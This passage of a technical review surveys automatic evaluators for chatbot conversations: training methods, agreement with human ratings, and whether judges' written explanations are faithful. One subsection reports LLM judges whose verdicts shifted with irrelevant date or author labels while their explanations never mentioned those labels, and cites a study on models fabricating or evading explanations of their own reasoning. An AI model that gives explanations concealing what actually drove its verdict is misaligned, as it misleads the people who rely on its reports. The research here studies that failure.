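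MTDEval's likelihood multiplies the judges' probabilities together, which is correct only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose five judges each have α = β = 0.8, all pick B, and the scores are equal. The formula gives B a probability of 0.999. If all five picked B for the same bad reason, such as its confident tone, they provide no more evidence than one judge, and the probability should be 0.8. Learning the reliabilities doesn't solve this, because a shared mistake and a correct consensus produce the same votes.

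The likelihood also leaves out ties. In the example about summer from P2-MTD, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the second conversation more logical, and the other four judges called the two equal. Training uses only Claude's vote, so this pair teaches MTDEval that the second conversation is more logical. If the likelihood included ties, the four ties would count as evidence that the two conversations are about equally logical.

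### Which direction do the scores run?

Training could produce reversed scores, with bad conversations scoring highest, because the likelihood stays the same if every score changes sign and each judge's hit rate α becomes 1 − β and correct-rejection rate β becomes 1 − α. In the worked example, B's probability from the scores falls from 0.76 to 0.24. The first judge's reliabilities become 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's become 0.4 and 0.3. The likelihood is then 0.12 × 0.24 + 0.27 × 0.76 = 0.234, the same as before.

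The judges' picks alone therefore can't show whether the evaluator is sound and the judges are competent, or the evaluator is reversed and the judges are usually wrong. Each dimension has its own reliabilities, so one could be reversed while the others are not.

Tang and colleagues start α and β at exactly 0.5, although starting them well above 0.5 would favour the sensible solution by assuming that the judges are usually right. At 0.5, every pick is equally probable whichever conversation is better, so the likelihood doesn't depend on the scores and the scoring network learns nothing at the first step. The reliabilities do change at that step, and with balanced labels they rise for judges who tend to agree with the network's initial scores and fall for judges who tend to disagree.

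The reliabilities also have a learning rate 200 times that of the network, so the network's starting weights can determine the direction. If those weights are random, the direction can be random too. ArmoRM's fixed layers don't prevent this, because the new network can use their output in either direction.

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues describe a constraint that rules out the reversed solution, but neither evaluator learned it. MTDEval's scores correlate positively with human ratings on every test set, and the reliabilities in the image study range from 0.73 to 0.96. Anyone retraining such a model could require α + β to be greater than 1 for each judge, since random guessing gives a sum of exactly 1. Checking the trained model's scores against a few dozen human comparisons would also reveal a reversal.

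In both studies, each judge's α and β were nearly equal, and both teams suggest that one number per judge might be enough. There is reason to expect this for conversations, because which one is called A is arbitrary. α and β should therefore differ mainly if a judge favours a position, and Tang and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the order changed a judge's answer.

### How MTDEval compares with large judges

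Tang and colleagues built Daily-MTD to test evaluators on everyday conversations. Ten computer science students each talked to two chatbots, and five specialists in language processing rated 600 of the conversations from 1 to 10, overall and on the ten dimensions. At least three of the five agreed on the overall rating of each conversation, and all five agreed for 45% of the conversations. This is unusually high agreement for a ten-point scale.

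The table compares MTDEval with other evaluators on Daily-MTD and three older sets. IEval contains conversations with chatbots designed to be empathetic. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena contain human comparisons of answers from general-purpose chatbots. Auto-J is a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B that writes an analysis with its rating, and SaMer is an 8-billion-parameter evaluator trained on preferences. The first two columns show Spearman correlations with human ratings, and the others show how often the evaluator picked the conversation that people preferred, excluding ties.

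| Evaluator | IEval ratings | Daily-MTD ratings | MT-Bench pairs | Chatbot Arena pairs | Daily-MTD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDEval | 0.617 | 0.523 | 91.9% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| ArmoRM | 0.547 | 0.373 | 80.5% | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| SaMer | 0.422 | 0.372 | 73.9% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Auto-J | 0.541 | 0.379 | 76.7% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.615 | 0.402 | 85.4% | 76.5% | 79.8% |
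| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.608 | 0.398 | 91.5% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 0.620 | 0.475 | 92.6% | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| Six large judges combined | 0.677 | 0.392 | 93.8% | 82.3% | 82.9% |

MTDEval and ArmoRM share most of their layers, so comparing them gives the best evidence for the training method. MTDEval picked the preferred conversation 11 to 12 percentage points more often than ArmoRM on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. It also roughly matched GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, much larger models from late 2025, on most comparisons.

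A majority vote of six large judges beat MTDEval on every set of pairs. When the tests included ties, the vote's lead on Daily-MTD grew from about one percentage point to more than six (71.7% against 65.3%). MTDEval declares a tie when two scores differ by less than 0.01, but it was trained without ties, so it had no examples of how close the scores of two equally good conversations should be.

MTDEval has the highest Spearman correlation in rating Daily-MTD conversations, but its Pearson correlation is 0.662, compared with 0.691 for GPT-4o and 0.714 for Gemini 3 Pro. Every large judge has a much higher Pearson than Spearman correlation on this set, probably because some of the conversations are obviously terrible and the rest are hard to rank. In one of the terrible ones, the chatbot's advice on avoiding computer viruses includes "maybe check the lights."

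People rated that conversation 3.0 out of 10, and MTDEval gave it 0.326 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues consider this closer to the human rating than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2, but how much closer depends on the conversion. Multiplying 0.326 by ten gives 3.3, while stretching it over the range from 1 to 10 gives 3.9, which is almost as far from 3.0 as Claude's 2 is. A score learned from comparisons has no fixed zero or unit, so a developer who wants ratings from 1 to 10 needs some human ratings to set the scale.

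People compared the answers directly for whole Chatbot Arena conversations and for MT-Bench. For the Daily-MTD and IEval pairs, Tang and colleagues derived the preferred conversation from separate human ratings, so those pairs can't show whether people compare conversations more reliably than they score them. The team cites earlier work for the claim that LLMs compare more reliably than they score, but doesn't test it.

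On individual dimensions, MTDEval is better at judging style than substance. The percentages are how often its choice matched the human choice on 300 Daily-MTD pairs, this time including ties.

| Dimension | MTDEval | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversationality | 79.0% | 72.4% | 58.7% | 59.0% |
| Creativity | 74.7% | 65.4% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 90.7% |
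| Relevance | 67.7% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Logicality | 68.3% | 70.8% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Average of all ten | 72.9% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 75.4% |

MTDEval has a higher average than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is better at finding false or irrelevant replies. Even the prompted Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as MTDEval, was 18 points better than MTDEval on relevance. MTDEval may do worse here because its small network takes a fixed vector as input and can't work through a claim step by step.

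### Do five judges help more than one?

Tang and colleagues also trained five versions of MTDEval, each on one judge's answers. The version trained on all five judges beat every single-judge version at both rating and comparing conversations. Some of this advantage may come from more usable data. GPT-4o called 2,788 of the pairs ties on overall quality, so a version trained on its answers alone learns overall quality from 8,543 pairs. With five judges, a pair is dropped only if all five call it a tie.

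Changing the panel of judges had small effects. Removing DeepSeek-R1, which the team describes as the most reliable judge, lowered correlations with human ratings by 0.006 to 0.019 and accuracy on pairs by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Adding OpenAI's o4-mini as a sixth judge improved most results, by at most 2.2 points. On the 300 Daily-MTD pairs, differences of that size could be due to chance. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably choose two or three strong judges and use the savings to label more pairs.

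### Speed and missing reasons

On two consumer graphics cards, MTDEval took 0.10 seconds to rate a conversation and Auto-J took 2.32 seconds. At those speeds, rating 100,000 conversations would take less than three hours with MTDEval and more than 64 hours with Auto-J. Auto-J is slower because it generates a written analysis one token at a time, while MTDEval processes the conversation once and returns a number.

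Skipping the text doesn't account for all of the measured differences. ArmoRM also returns only scores and has nearly the same layers as MTDEval, but it took 0.75 seconds. DynaEval, with only 125 million parameters, took 0.13 seconds. The software must have affected these timings, so they are a rough guide at best.

Tang and colleagues write that the judges explained their answers before choosing, although the prompt they print requests only labels. Either way, training used only the labels, and MTDEval produces no explanations. In the example about the time, it gave the first conversation 0.723 and the second 0.674, in agreement with the human preference. The first may have scored higher because the chatbot answered the question, even though a chatbot without access to a clock could only have invented the time, or because of the later advice about managing work. A developer can't tell which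 from the scores. GPT-4o rated the conversations equal, contrary to the human preference, but a reader can check the reason it gave, that both chatbots encouraged the user to rest.

SaMer, published in 2025 by a team that overlaps with MTDEval's, predicts which dimensions matter for a request, scores the reply on each, and combines the scores into an overall score using weights that also depend on the request. Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for empathy. If the user asked about a medicine and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the overall score is 0.78. If the user is grieving and the weights are reversed, it is 0.42.

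The weights show which quality lowered the score, but not which sentence lowered it. They also let one evaluator apply different standards to a factual question and a request for comfort, which a fixed average can't do. SaMer's weak results in the comparison above don't show whether this idea works, because SaMer was trained mainly on single exchanges and the test conversations are longer.

### Preferences between evaluations

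A developer who wants written reasons can apply preference training to the evaluations themselves. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator called Themis to write a short analysis and then a rating from 1 to 5. During part of its training, Themis learned from pairs of evaluations of the same text, one presumably better than the other.

The data come from NLG-Eval, a corpus that combines 58 human-rated datasets from nine kinds of text generation. Hu and colleagues report about half a million examples, but their counts for the nine tasks add up to about 647,000. Dialogue contributes 91,111 examples from 17 datasets, and more than half of the corpus is machine translation. Many of the datasets named the quality being rated without defining it, so the team wrote the missing definitions.

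The human ratings came without explanations, so GPT-4 wrote the explanations. It evaluated each example ten times, with enough randomness to produce different answers. Hu and colleagues then used three checks to choose reliable training examples.

One reply in the conversation about the cat in Lisbon is "She's hiding, so she already feels at home". Suppose GPT-4 rates its coherence as 2 seven times, 3 twice and 5 once. The most common rating is 2, and its share of the ratings, 0.7, is the example's self-consistency. The team favoured examples with high self-consistency and kept only the evaluations that gave the most common rating.

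They then converted that rating and the human one to the same scale and favoured examples where the two were close. Finally, they had GPT-4 reread the evaluations to check that each analysis matched its rating and discussed the requested quality. For example, an analysis that praises the reply's grammar should fail this check if the task was to judge coherence.

These checks catch different errors. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake ten times, the example has perfect self-consistency, but the human rating may expose the error. A correct rating with a bad reason is harder to catch, because only GPT-4 checks the reasons. The selection also favours easy examples, since GPT-4 and people are least likely to agree on borderline replies.

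Hu and colleagues balanced the selection across tasks, qualities and ratings, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the remaining 67,180 examples. Next, they trained the model on 10,000 pairs of GPT-4's evaluations. In each pair, the preferred evaluation gives the most common rating and the rejected one a different rating. For the reply about the cat, an evaluation that gives a 2 would be preferred and the evaluation that gives a 5 would be rejected.

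The training method is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. For the preferred evaluation, let u be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. Let v be the same quantity for the rejected evaluation. The loss is

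−log S(b(u − v) − m|R₁ − R₂|)

where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), R₁ and R₂ are the two ratings, b controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and m is 1. Without the last term, this is ordinary DPO, which uses the Bradley-Terry model.

The last term requires a wider separation when the ratings are further apart. Suppose the preferred rating is 2 and b(u − v) has reached 2. If the rejected rating is 3, the loss is −log S(2 − 1) = 0.31. If the rejected rating is 5, the loss is −log S(2 − 3) = 1.31. Ordinary DPO would give a loss of 0.13 in both cases. Training therefore pushes Themis away from a rating of 5, which is a much worse error, more strongly than from a rating of 3.

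Across six kinds of text, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.508 after fine-tuning alone, 0.528 with ordinary DPO and 0.542 with the modified version. The base model mattered about as much, since using Llama-2-13B instead of Llama-3-8B lowered the final figure to 0.500. Careful data selection also helped, as the average was only 0.476 with 67,000 randomly chosen examples and 0.493 with the whole corpus. Hu and colleagues report only averages for these comparisons, so the gain for dialogue alone could be larger or smaller.

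On Topical-Chat replies, Themis's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.725 with human ratings, compared with 0.746 for GPT-4, 0.605 for X-Eval and 0.425 for Auto-J. Auto-J was at a disadvantage because it can't rate a specific quality on request, so Hu and colleagues compared its overall score with the human ratings of each quality. Themis beat GPT-4 on average over the six tasks (0.542 against 0.521), but not on dialogue or translation.

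GPT-4's result depends heavily on the prompt. With the scoring form used in the earlier comparison with X-Eval, its correlation on Topical-Chat was 0.588, well below Themis's. The two GPT-4 results differ by more than GPT-4 and Themis do.

Hu and colleagues kept the test replies out of the training data. But NLG-Eval also includes 18,000 ratings of Topical-Chat conversations from the DSTC10 competition, and they don't list these among the datasets they excluded. So Themis may have trained on very similar conversations, in which case 0.725 is too high an estimate for unfamiliar ones.

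The preference labels are a poor measure of the quality of the written analyses, because nobody compared the two analyses in a pair and the label depends entirely on which rating GPT-4 gave most often. Suppose nine evaluations of a friendly reply are positive and rate it 4, while the tenth identifies a contradiction with an earlier turn and rates it 2. The tenth is rejected, even though it contains the most useful observation. Comparing it with the human annotators' rating won't help if they also missed the contradiction.

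The loss covers every word of both evaluations, so training can make a sound criticism less probable just because an unusual rating followed it. Asking people which of two analyses is more accurate would give a better signal but cost more. *SpeechCritic* included human preferences between explanations but used them to test its judges.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether Themis rates each quality independently. They altered texts in ways meant to harm only one quality, such as fluency, and measured how much the other ratings changed. On summaries of dialogues, the average change was 0.84 for Themis and 1.16 for GPT-4. Neither figure is close to zero, though some of the alterations may have harmed more than one quality. Chen, Babkin and colleagues later found that Themis's scores for different qualities were closely correlated, which also suggests that it separates them poorly.

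## What do written explanations add, and do they match the ratings?

Written explanations make an evaluator slower, as the comparison of Auto-J with MTDEval showed, but they can make up for this in four ways. They can make the rating more accurate, let a person check it, help a chatbot repair its reply, or give the evaluator more to learn from in training. Evidence for one of these benefits is only weak evidence for the others.

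### Does writing the reasons first improve the rating?

The ECoh models write their reasons before their judgement so that the judgement can depend on them. Such an evaluator chooses its score s with probability P(s | x, r), where x is the conversation and r the reasons. An evaluator that scores first uses P(s | x) instead. If the reply about a cat is "She's hiding, so she already feels at home", an evaluator that has just written that frightened cats hide is more likely to give a low score. A mistaken reason also makes a mistaken score more likely.

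In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) tested the effect of order on four OpenAI models from 2023. The models scored 25 sets of four to six dialogues written by a language model. Each set contained at least one problem, such as a repetition or a contradiction. The scale ran from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), so higher scores are harsher. The table gives average scores for three of the models.

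| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

GPT-4-0613 scored about two points more harshly when it wrote its reasons before the score, while writing them afterward made almost no difference. Both GPT-3.5 models also scored more harshly with reasons first, but GPT-4-1106 did not.

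GPT-4-1106's average score rose by almost a point when it was prompted to give reasons after the score, even though it gave the score before writing them. The instruction to point out the issues probably made it stricter. Comparing scores with and without explanations can therefore measure the effect of a changed prompt as well as the effect of the written reasons.

Every set had a known problem, so the harsher scores may be better, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with human ratings. The effect also depended on five special rules in the prompt, such as prioritizing the number of issues over their impact. Without these rules, most scores fell and the order mattered less.

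Newer work gives better evidence that reasoning helps, at least for small judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of up to four billion parameters with and without a reasoning step. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, the average score was 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without.

The benefit is less certain for strong judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examined consistency, such as whether a judge that scored one answer higher also picked it in a direct comparison. When told to give a verdict without reasons, most judges did worse on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse, but a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and neither study tested agreement with human ratings of open-domain dialogue.

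Whether the explanation comes before or after the score in the visible answer should also matter less for models that reason privately before answering, since they write some reasoning before the score either way.

### Do explanations help people check a rating?

In a small experiment in SODA-EVAL, five people rated 100 replies from 1 to 5 after reading only the reply and the conversation before it. They then saw the list of faults GPT-4 had found, but not GPT-4's rating, and could revise their own ratings. The Spearman correlation between their average rating and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The average correlation between each person's ratings and the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

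Mendonça and colleagues suggest that such lists could help crowdworkers find more faults. This fits the finding that people changed their ratings only where GPT-4 had listed a fault, and mostly lowered them. A reader can easily miss a contradiction with something said several turns earlier but recognise it at once when it is pointed out.

The same figures could mean that the list swayed the five people who saw it. People who read a confident description of a fault may lower their rating even if they would have dismissed the fault on their own. Some of the listed faults were probably false alarms, because the annotators who checked GPT-4's findings separately rejected about a quarter of its coherence and common-sense faults. The higher agreement among the five people doesn't rule out this influence, since they all saw the same list.

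Adding false faults to some of the lists would help separate the two readings. If ratings fell as much for false faults as for real ones, people were following GPT-4. Having a second group rate the replies again without a list would show how much ratings change on a second look alone. Without such a test, 0.73 is the fairer estimate of GPT-4's agreement with people, because the revised human ratings were no longer independent of GPT-4.

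Reading many explanations together can also reveal a judge's standard. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), an LLM judge gave low scores to some interpretations of people's remarks that human raters had scored highly. It also gave top scores to some responses that stayed close to the speaker's topic but interpreted almost nothing. The scores alone would have shown that the judge and the human raters disagreed, but the explanations suggested why. They often included the objection that something was "not explicitly stated", which showed that the judge was penalising reasonable inferences about what a speaker felt or meant.

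### Plausible, correct and faithful explanations

A diagnosis like this depends on the quality of the explanations. Suppose the woman in Lisbon whose cat is hiding gets the reply "How is your dog settling in?", and an evaluator rates it 2 out of 5. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is correct if its claims about the reply are true and justify the rating, as with "The user has a cat, not a dog". It is faithful if the fault it describes led to the rating.

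The explanation about the cat would be correct but unfaithful if the evaluator had really marked the reply down for being short. A developer can test this by changing "dog" to "cat" in the reply and having the evaluator rate it again. If the rating stays at 2, the contradiction wasn't keeping it low.

A faithful explanation can also be incorrect. For example, ECoh may really have rejected the advice about finding shade because it wrongly classified the advice as a contradiction. A correct but unfaithful explanation is harder to deal with because it hides the real cause of the rating.

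Vague explanations often sound plausible, since "Answer A is more accurate" suits almost any comparison that A wins. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies a stricter test, using only comparisons that the judge got right. A second model decides whether the judge's explanation identifies a specific, substantive strength or flaw. General praise and remarks about formatting do not pass. The test measures whether the stated reason is correct, but a judge could pass and still have chosen for some other reason.

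### Do judges mention what changed their verdict?

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested the faithfulness of judges' explanations by adding irrelevant labels to the prompts. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. In one test, the prompt said that one text was from 1950 and the other from 2025, and the researchers then swapped the dates. Only the dates changed, so a judge that changed its choice should have mentioned them in its explanation.

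The table shows some of the results. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text under one order of labels and under the other.

| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
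| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

GPT-4o favoured texts with the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned the date. A quarter of Gemma-3-27B's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels made no overall difference to its choices. The presence or absence of a label in an explanation therefore doesn't prove whether the label affected the choice.

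Faithful explanations would not need to mention the label when it made no difference to the choice. With a shift of 30 points, that may be true of most choices, but the label changed some of them, so a mention rate of zero is too low.

The prompt required the judges to choose before giving a reason, so they had already chosen when they began to explain. The results don't show how faithful the explanations would be if the judges wrote them before choosing. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

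*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) varied when the judges gave their reasons. Five open models with seven to nine billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, which in most experiments were two paraphrases with the same content. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program. The judges first saw the labels swapped and then corrected.

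When the judges gave a direct verdict with a short explanation, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the correction. When they first worked through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they still changed 76–82%. They changed only 5–22% when they had to write notes that quoted or cited the texts, could not edit the notes afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. Writing reasons first is evidently not enough to stop a label from affecting the verdict, though it may be enough if the reasons are tied to quotations.

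With no labels, the judges that used locked notes called 82–94% of the pairs equal, while those that gave a direct verdict almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the same tendency to call ties could hide useful distinctions between replies that differ slightly.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict didn't, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to believe because they define the distance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of two explanations. A distance of 0.75 therefore requires c = −0.5, which would be very unusual for two short texts about the same summaries. The results on changed verdicts don't depend on this measure, but they come from summaries rather than dialogue and lack confidence intervals.

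*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models that reason before answering explain their answers truthfully. The researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning that led it to leave an expected item out of its answer, then asked why the item was missing and classed the reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. The same test could show whether a judge that reasons first explains its verdict truthfully afterwards.

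### Training evaluators to give sound reasons

Evaluator training often rewards only the final verdict. With two replies to choose from, a random choice is right half the time, so a correct verdict often comes with a poor explanation and gets the same reward as one with a good explanation. *R-Align* (2026) calls this "spurious correctness".

One version of SageLM, which judges spoken replies, often gave explanations that contradicted its scores because Ge and colleagues had trained it with a reward that did not depend on the explanations. The model was not penalized, for example, for praising a reply in the explanation and giving it a low score. The reward for accuracy was exp(−(ŝ − s)²/(2σ²)), where s is the correct score, ŝ is the model's score and σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

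Fine-tuning SageLM on labels with GPT-4's explanations worked better than fine-tuning it on labels alone. The paper's diagram of SageLM's output puts the verdict before the explanation. If training used the same order, the explanations could not have influenced the verdicts they accompanied, and any benefit would have come from what the model learned by practising writing explanations.

Training models on human explanations doesn't always help. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 12,000 comparisons that included human critiques. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 65.2 for Gemma3-12B but fell from 62.9 to 61.4 for Qwen3-4B.

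EnGRICH, their own method, uses the human critiques to check the evaluator's explanations. One helper model learns from the critiques to list the key points that a good comparison of two replies should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the evaluator's explanation. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the explanation's quality is

q = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

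If an explanation matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong, q is 6/9, or 0.67. If it omits both remaining points instead, q is 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. A wrong verdict earns no reward, and a correct one earns 1 + λq, where λ controls how much the explanation counts. The helper models also assess explanations for another 48,000 comparisons that have preference labels but no human critiques.

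If every attempt at a comparison gives the wrong verdict, all the attempts earn the same reward and the evaluator learns nothing. In that case, EnGRICH has the evaluator revise one attempt using the list of key points and the marks. EnGRICH doesn't tell the evaluator which reply people preferred or that its verdict was wrong, so the evaluator can't simply switch its answer.

Gemma3-12B's average score rose to 70.3 with EnGRICH, compared with 67.4 for reinforcement learning that rewarded only format and correct verdicts. On a set of comparisons with human critiques, 17% of EnGRICH's correct verdicts had an explanation that largely missed the human critique's core arguments, down from 26% without the reward for key points. GPT-5.5 made these assessments, so the percentages depend on how it read the critiques.

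Even the full version recovered little of the detail in the human reasoning. On comparisons that all the tested evaluators judged correctly, the F1 between its points and those in the human critiques was only 19.4 out of 100, compared with 15.0 without the reward. People seldom write down every valid point, so some of the mismatch isn't error. But an evaluator can clearly reach the same verdict as people through a different argument.

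*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter reward. It multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for agreement with human reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward. The agreement score is higher when the matching reasons come earlier. Suppose a person gave four reasons and the evaluator gives three. If the evaluator's first and third reasons match, the agreement score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its second and third match, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29.

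Human critiques are expensive, and Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator without them in *ReflectRM*. They had the evaluator write several analyses of the same two replies, then paired analyses that led to a correct verdict with analyses that led to a wrong one. The evaluator learned to choose the better analysis as well as the better reply.

To judge a new pair of replies, ReflectRM writes eight analyses. It picks the most confident one, measured by the average log-probability of its least probable tokens, and compares the other seven with it. The verdict is decided by a vote among the analyses that ReflectRM prefers to this one. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 72.7% before training, 73.5% after training on verdicts alone, and 75.2% after training on analyses as well. Adding the vote raised it to 76.4%.

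The larger Qwen3-8B gained less, reaching 77.3% compared with 76.1% when trained on verdicts alone. On one of the four benchmarks, its score fell from 76.0% to 73.3%. Some of the gain from voting may come simply from making eight attempts instead of one.

ReflectRM has the same weakness as Themis, since it treats an analysis as better if it led to the right answer. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) address this by checking whether an explanation is valid and whether it supports the verdict. When several explanations lead to the same correct verdict, their method can still pair a strong one with a weak one for training. They report better verdicts and explanations than those of strong judges trained by other methods.

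Training an evaluator on better explanations may also help the chatbots that learn from it. Li and colleagues used each evaluator to train a small Qwen3 chatbot for 100 steps. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the chatbot's score rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with EnGRICH and fell to 83.7 with the evaluator trained only on verdicts.

None of these gains establishes faithfulness. An evaluator could learn to write the reasons people usually give and still choose the longer reply.

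### Can a chatbot use an explanation to repair its reply?

An explanation of what is wrong with an answer doesn't always include a way to fix it. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator to give a score, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer, in that order. For the question about the dog, the reason might be that the user has a cat, and the suggestion might be to replace "dog" with "cat". The evaluator also writes its own criteria for each answer and makes a separate suggestion for each criterion.

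GPT-5 rated 73.2% of the rewritten answers as better than the originals and 6.7% as worse. It compared them on one criterion at a time, so a rewrite rated as better could be worse on another criterion. GPT-5 had also written the training examples, which may have made it favour this style of revision. The questions were mathematics and reasoning problems, and a missing step in an answer is easier to identify than a lack of warmth in a conversation.

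A model may also improve a draft just by trying again. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Qwen3-8B revised the same writing-benchmark drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 before revision.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
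| Trained critic's comments on another draft | +0.55 |
| Comments from the untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| Trained critic's comments on this draft | +2.78 |

Revising without any feedback would have produced about a third of the best gain. The rest depended on comments specific to the draft, since comments on another draft were worse than no comments. The trained critic, with eight billion parameters, was more useful than the much larger gpt-oss-120B.

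Kim and colleagues trained the critic with a reward based on the whole revision. A judge reads the draft, the critique and the new version, then assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer model followed the critique and whether the new version improved on that weakness. This avoids rewarding the critic when the writer model ignored its advice and improved something else.

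The usefulness of a critique also depended on the model that received it. In a separate comparison of untrained models, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same writer model didn't reliably follow them better or gain more from them. Larger writer models gained more from the same critique, so a developer should test an evaluator's feedback on the chatbot that will use it. Kim and colleagues tested creative writing and research reports. A chatbot could use feedback this way only on a draft reply it had not yet sent.

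A correct explanation can still be poor advice if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations of why a request had been denied when there were several grounds for denial. If an explanation names only one ground, the person can deal with it and still be refused. Three LLM judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for the correctness of their reasons, but these ratings barely distinguished advice that would work from advice that wouldn't. An explanation whose advice would work had only a 0.56 to 0.62 chance of being rated above one whose advice would fail, counting ties as half, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

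The judges did better when the question was whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. The figure was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. A developer who wants to use explanations to repair replies could similarly ask whether a reply would be good once the chatbot had fixed every fault listed.

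## How closely do the ratings agree with human judgement?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, the correlation between evaluators' ratings of conversations and human ratings ranges from about 0 to 0.9. Some of this variation comes from real differences between evaluators, and the rest comes from the choice of conversations, the people who rated them and how researchers combined the ratings. A correlation therefore means little without these details.

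### Twelve judges and six languages

Mendonça and colleagues built MEDAL because most older meta-evaluation benchmarks contain replies from outdated chatbots, either in English or translated from it. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B simulated users, each with an assigned language, persona and scene, such as dropping something and feeling annoyed. Gemini 2.0 Flash checked every user message and sent unnatural ones back for rewriting. The simulated users held 38,400 conversations with the eight chatbots. GPT-4.1 then removed 6.4% of the conversations, leaving 35,927, mostly because the simulated user had started acting as the chatbot.

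Ten annotators, all linguists or computational linguists, judged 600 of these dialogues, 100 each in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. They marked which of eight faults were present and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 overall. German and Spanish had one annotator each, and the other languages had two. Twelve LLM judges then did the same task with the same guidelines. The table shows Pearson correlations between the LLM and human overall ratings.

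| Without reasoning | Correlation | With reasoning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.321 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.371 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.446 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.430 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.455 | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.432 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 0.470 | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.460 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.477 | o3 | 0.491 |

Even o3, the best judge, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings (0.491² = 0.24).

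Mendonça and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently do better, but the overall ratings only partly support this. DeepSeek and Gemini gained the most, but the two models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. GPT-5 gives the cleanest comparison because only a setting changed, and it did slightly worse with reasoning. Qwen3-Next did too, although with 600 dialogues, both gaps of one or two hundredths could be chance. Reasoning helped more clearly with finding faults. Outside OpenAI's models, judges that reasoned missed fewer faults, especially lapses in empathy and common sense.

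### Which faults do the judges miss?

For each fault, Mendonça and colleagues computed one F1 for dialogues that have the fault and another for dialogues that don't. All twelve judges did about as well as people at recognising dialogues without a given fault, but when a fault is rare, a judge can score well on this measure without ever detecting it. If 30 of the 600 dialogues lack empathy, a judge that never reports a lack of empathy has an F1 of 2 × 570/(2 × 570 + 30) = 0.97 for the other 570.

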